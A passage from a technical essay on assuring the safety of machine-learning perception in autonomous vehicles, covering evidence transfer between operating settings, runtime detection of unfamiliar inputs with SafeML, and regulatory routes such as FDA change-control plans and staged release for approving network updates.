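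A third possibility is to run a second version of the network on the same images without giving it control, and have a person review the recording when the two versions disagree. This can reveal unsuspected blind spots, but not those both versions share. If each version misses one person in 1,000 and the correlation between their misses is 0.6, as it was for some of the image networks that Gottschalk and colleagues tested, they share about 60 per cent of their misses. The comparison can therefore reveal at most 40 per cent of the misses of the version in control. A laser scanner or a fixed ceiling sensor would probably reveal more because it works differently.

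These methods need detailed records. Salako and Muhammad describe logging every decision with the software version, the conditions and the sensor data needed to review it. People then judge the right answer by a rule that does not use the system's own score. In an American field trial they cite, cars recorded data ten times a second along with video, and analysts later added the lighting, weather and road layout. A truck maker can use such details to count failures separately for each version and condition, so that an update or change of season doesn't make years of records almost unusable.

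### Carrying evidence over to a new setting

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to try to count part of a truck's clean record when its surroundings change. Discarding the whole record would waste evidence, but counting all of it would assume that the new setting is no harder than the old one.

One example is a self-driving car that meets adverse scenarios 14 per cent of the time in autumn and winter and 9 per cent in spring and summer. The car stays the same, and its record from the colder months has to support a claim about the warmer ones. For each half of the year, the assessor is 80 per cent confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. She is also 90 per cent confident that it is no worse in the warmer months than in the colder ones. She wants to claim that it fails in at most one scenario in 1,000 in the warmer months.

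The 90 per cent confidence is a judgement. The fall from 14 to 9 per cent supports it, but the confidence can't be calculated from those shares. The belief could be wrong if the failures have a cause that nobody counted as adverse. For example, a truck may meet fewer wet floors in summer but more glare through open dock doors.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report 84.4 per cent confidence in the claim after 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting and none in the old. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises this to 89.9 per cent. They estimate that these 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones.

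The benefit levels off because the old record can remove only part of the doubt. One set of starting beliefs that meets all the stated conditions shows why:

| Chance of failure, old setting | Chance of failure, new setting | Starting belief | Chance of 1,000 old and 200 new scenarios without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 0.887 |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.360 |
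| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.301 |
| Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.819 |

A long clean record in winter, the old setting, is strong evidence against the car in the third row, which is unreliable in both settings. It is no evidence against the car in the last row, which never fails in winter but is unreliable in summer, so only summer scenarios can rule that car out.

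The table also gives reason to doubt the published figures. Weighting each row by its starting belief gives 85.4 per cent confidence in the claim, so 89.9 per cent can't be the least favourable result under the conditions as printed. The paper omits its proof, and an assessor should have someone repeat the calculation before relying on the exchange rate. With 10,000 old scenarios instead of 1,000, confidence in this example would fall to about 75 per cent, because a car that never fails in winter is the most likely to produce such a long record.

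Zhao and colleagues found a related paradox in 2020. A car that had driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality could still need significantly more testing in a second city, even though the assessor was 80 per cent confident that the second city was safer. This was because her direct confidence in the car applied only to the first city.

If the exchange rate holds, every number becomes about 100 times larger at the truck's stricter limit, so 100,000 failure-free demands in the old warehouse would replace about 12,000 in the new one. That would be a useful reduction, but most of the testing would remain. The calculation assumes an unchanged system, so it does not apply to a retrained network. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to later work.

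### Detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation

Some changes are unannounced, so a system may have to detect unfamiliar inputs itself. SafeML is a family of methods that compare incoming data with the training data while a system runs. *Q-SafeML* (2025) explains that this comparison helps estimate a possible loss of accuracy and call in a person, but that choosing the alarm threshold remains difficult.

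Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, applied SafeML to a simulated convoy of vehicles that uses a neural network to read traffic signs. When the network reads a sign as 60 km/h, for example, SafeML compares the distributions of red, green and blue values in the image with those in the training images of 60 km/h signs. It measures the difference by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average shift in values that would turn one distribution into the other. Random resampling then gives a p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if the image came from the same source as the training images.

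If the p-value for any of the three colours is 0.01 or less, SafeML marks the reading as unreliable. A second model combines this mark with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. In one example with normal speed and distance, the mark raised the probability of the most critical state to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent in a similar case without the mark. The vehicle then switched to a simpler form of cruise control.

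Arshadizadeh and colleagues give ten examples but no overall error rate. SafeML raised an alarm in eight, two of them false because the network had read the sign correctly. They acknowledge that it occasionally misses errors but don't say how often. They also concentrated on signs the network had misread, so the examples don't show how often SafeML would reject ordinary images. It might do so often, because a single photograph usually has a narrower range of colours than hundreds of pooled training images.

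Colour would be a poor guide for the truck, because a crouching person has nearly the same colours as a standing one. If the network misses the person, SafeML would compare the image with training images of empty aisles, which look very similar.

For runway detection, Dario and colleagues checked four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the image is) and the amount of edges. If each check rejects 1 per cent of ordinary images, the four together reject between 1 and 4 per cent. At ten images a second, the truck would raise 360 to 1,440 alarms an hour. Checking these properties across a whole week of images seems more useful, because it could reveal that the owner has replaced the lights and prompt new tests.

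Could a developer exclude a missed person from the count because the image was unlike the training data? The target covers every demand in the specified conditions, whether or not the training data contained anything similar. Suppose three demands in 10,000 are of a new kind, the network fails on half of them, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of those failures in time. The undetected failures add

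0.0003 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.000015

to the PFD, which is one and a half times the truck's whole allowance. If the situation lies outside the specified conditions and the truck was supposed to stop on leaving them, driving on is a dangerous failure too.

### Choosing how to approve an update

When developers find a blind spot, they will usually want to retrain the network. They then have to decide how much evidence the new version needs before it reaches customers.

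| Route | Main risk that remains | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Full revalidation | Rare failures that the tests were too small to reveal, and harm from the old version during the delay | The independent assessor, and the notified body if it certified the detector |
| Regression tests with an impact analysis | Side effects that nobody predicted | The same people, unless they have agreed that the maker may approve minor changes |
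| Changes approved in advance | A change that passes criteria that were too weak | The regulator approves the plan, then the maker approves each change under it |
| Staged release | Harm to people at the first sites | The assessor and any required authority, before the first stage |

Full revalidation repeats every test. If the original claim needed 299,572 failure-free demands, the new claim needs the same number. This provides the strongest evidence, but during testing, trucks still using the old network continue to miss people the update should help them detect.

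Regression tests check that a change has not broken anything that worked before. Engineers analyse which parts the change could affect, then repeat the relevant tests. For a new brake controller, they can repeat the stopping tests and keep the evidence about the network. Retraining can alter every internal number in the network, so its effects have no such clear boundary. If the new version passes 3,000 independent recorded approaches that the old one also passed, the result shows only that newly introduced failures occur in at most about one demand in 1,000, which is a hundred times the allowance.

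Developers should therefore look at individual cases as well as the total score. A new version that corrects twelve old failures and introduces three new ones scores better, but those three may represent groups of people the truck always stopped for when it ran the old version.

### Changes approved in advance

In the US, a medical device maker can avoid filing a new application for every update by submitting a plan for future changes, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews together with the device. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, set out how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three elements.

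The plan should contain only a few specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on more data of the same type or accepting images from another model of scanner. The maker compares each new version with both the original and the one before it, because small losses can add up. If each version could be 2 percentage points worse than the one before it, the fifth update could be 10 points worse than the original and still pass a comparison with the fourth.

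If a new version does not meet the criteria set in advance, the maker must not release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. FDA also asks makers who reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about that data.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports an update under such a plan. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose a lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version if those data are missing. On the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease, the second version detected 44.6 per cent of cases and the first detected 41.0 per cent, a difference of 3.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval −1.2 to 9.1). The plan allowed a loss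 of up to 10 points, so the update passed.

Several of the researchers work for the maker, but the criteria were fixed beforehand and the comparison is easy to follow. It supports the conclusion that the new version is not much worse. The improvement, three more patients, could be due to chance. A margin of 10 percentage points would be far too wide for the truck, because it is 10,000 times the whole allowance. A truck maker could use the procedure, but would need far stricter criteria and far more demands.

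European law has a similar rule. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change in the first one. The Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be. Because machinery has left the Act's main regime, it is unclear whether truck makers will get an equivalent rule. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes a plan to introduce such advance approval for medical devices in the EU, and notes that it helps only with changes that makers can foresee.

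### Staged release

A maker can also install the new version on a few trucks first and add more if nothing goes wrong. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calls this common practice for self-driving cars and cites an argument by Bishop and colleagues that it is inevitable, because a claim of extremely high dependability could always be wrong.

Suppose an update creates a blind spot that affects one demand in 1,000. If each truck runs 6,000 hours a year, 500 trucks would meet about 23,000 demands in four weeks and fail about 23 times. Ten trucks would meet about 460 demands and have a 37 per cent chance of at least one failure. Starting with ten trucks prevents most of the harm, but it will probably not reveal the problem in four weeks. The ten trucks would have to run for about 26 weeks to have a 95 per cent chance of revealing a failure.

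The maker can reduce the risk during this period by limiting the trucks to 0.3 metres per second, or by relying on a laser scanner that can stop them without the network. With the scanner, developers can count the people it detected but the network missed, and learn from those misses without anyone being hit.

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) doubt that developers can show that a machine learning system is safe enough at first sale to need no later changes, as traditional safety engineering assumes. They would allow release when the expected level of safety is acceptable, even with a real chance that the risk is higher than hoped, provided that feedback from use quickly reduces the uncertainty. This realistically describes how developers learn about rare failures, but the people in the first warehouses bear the extra risk and may not know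 they are part of a trial.

Bishop and colleagues offer a way to limit that risk. As Salako and Muhammad summarise it, their method calculates a cautious lower bound on the chance of getting through a fixed future period without a failure, and ties the pace of release to that bound. A truck maker and its assessor could agree before each stage on its size and length, and on what to do if a truck fails to detect a person. The obvious response is to return every truck to the old version, unless that version has a worse blind spot, in which case the trucks should stay parked.
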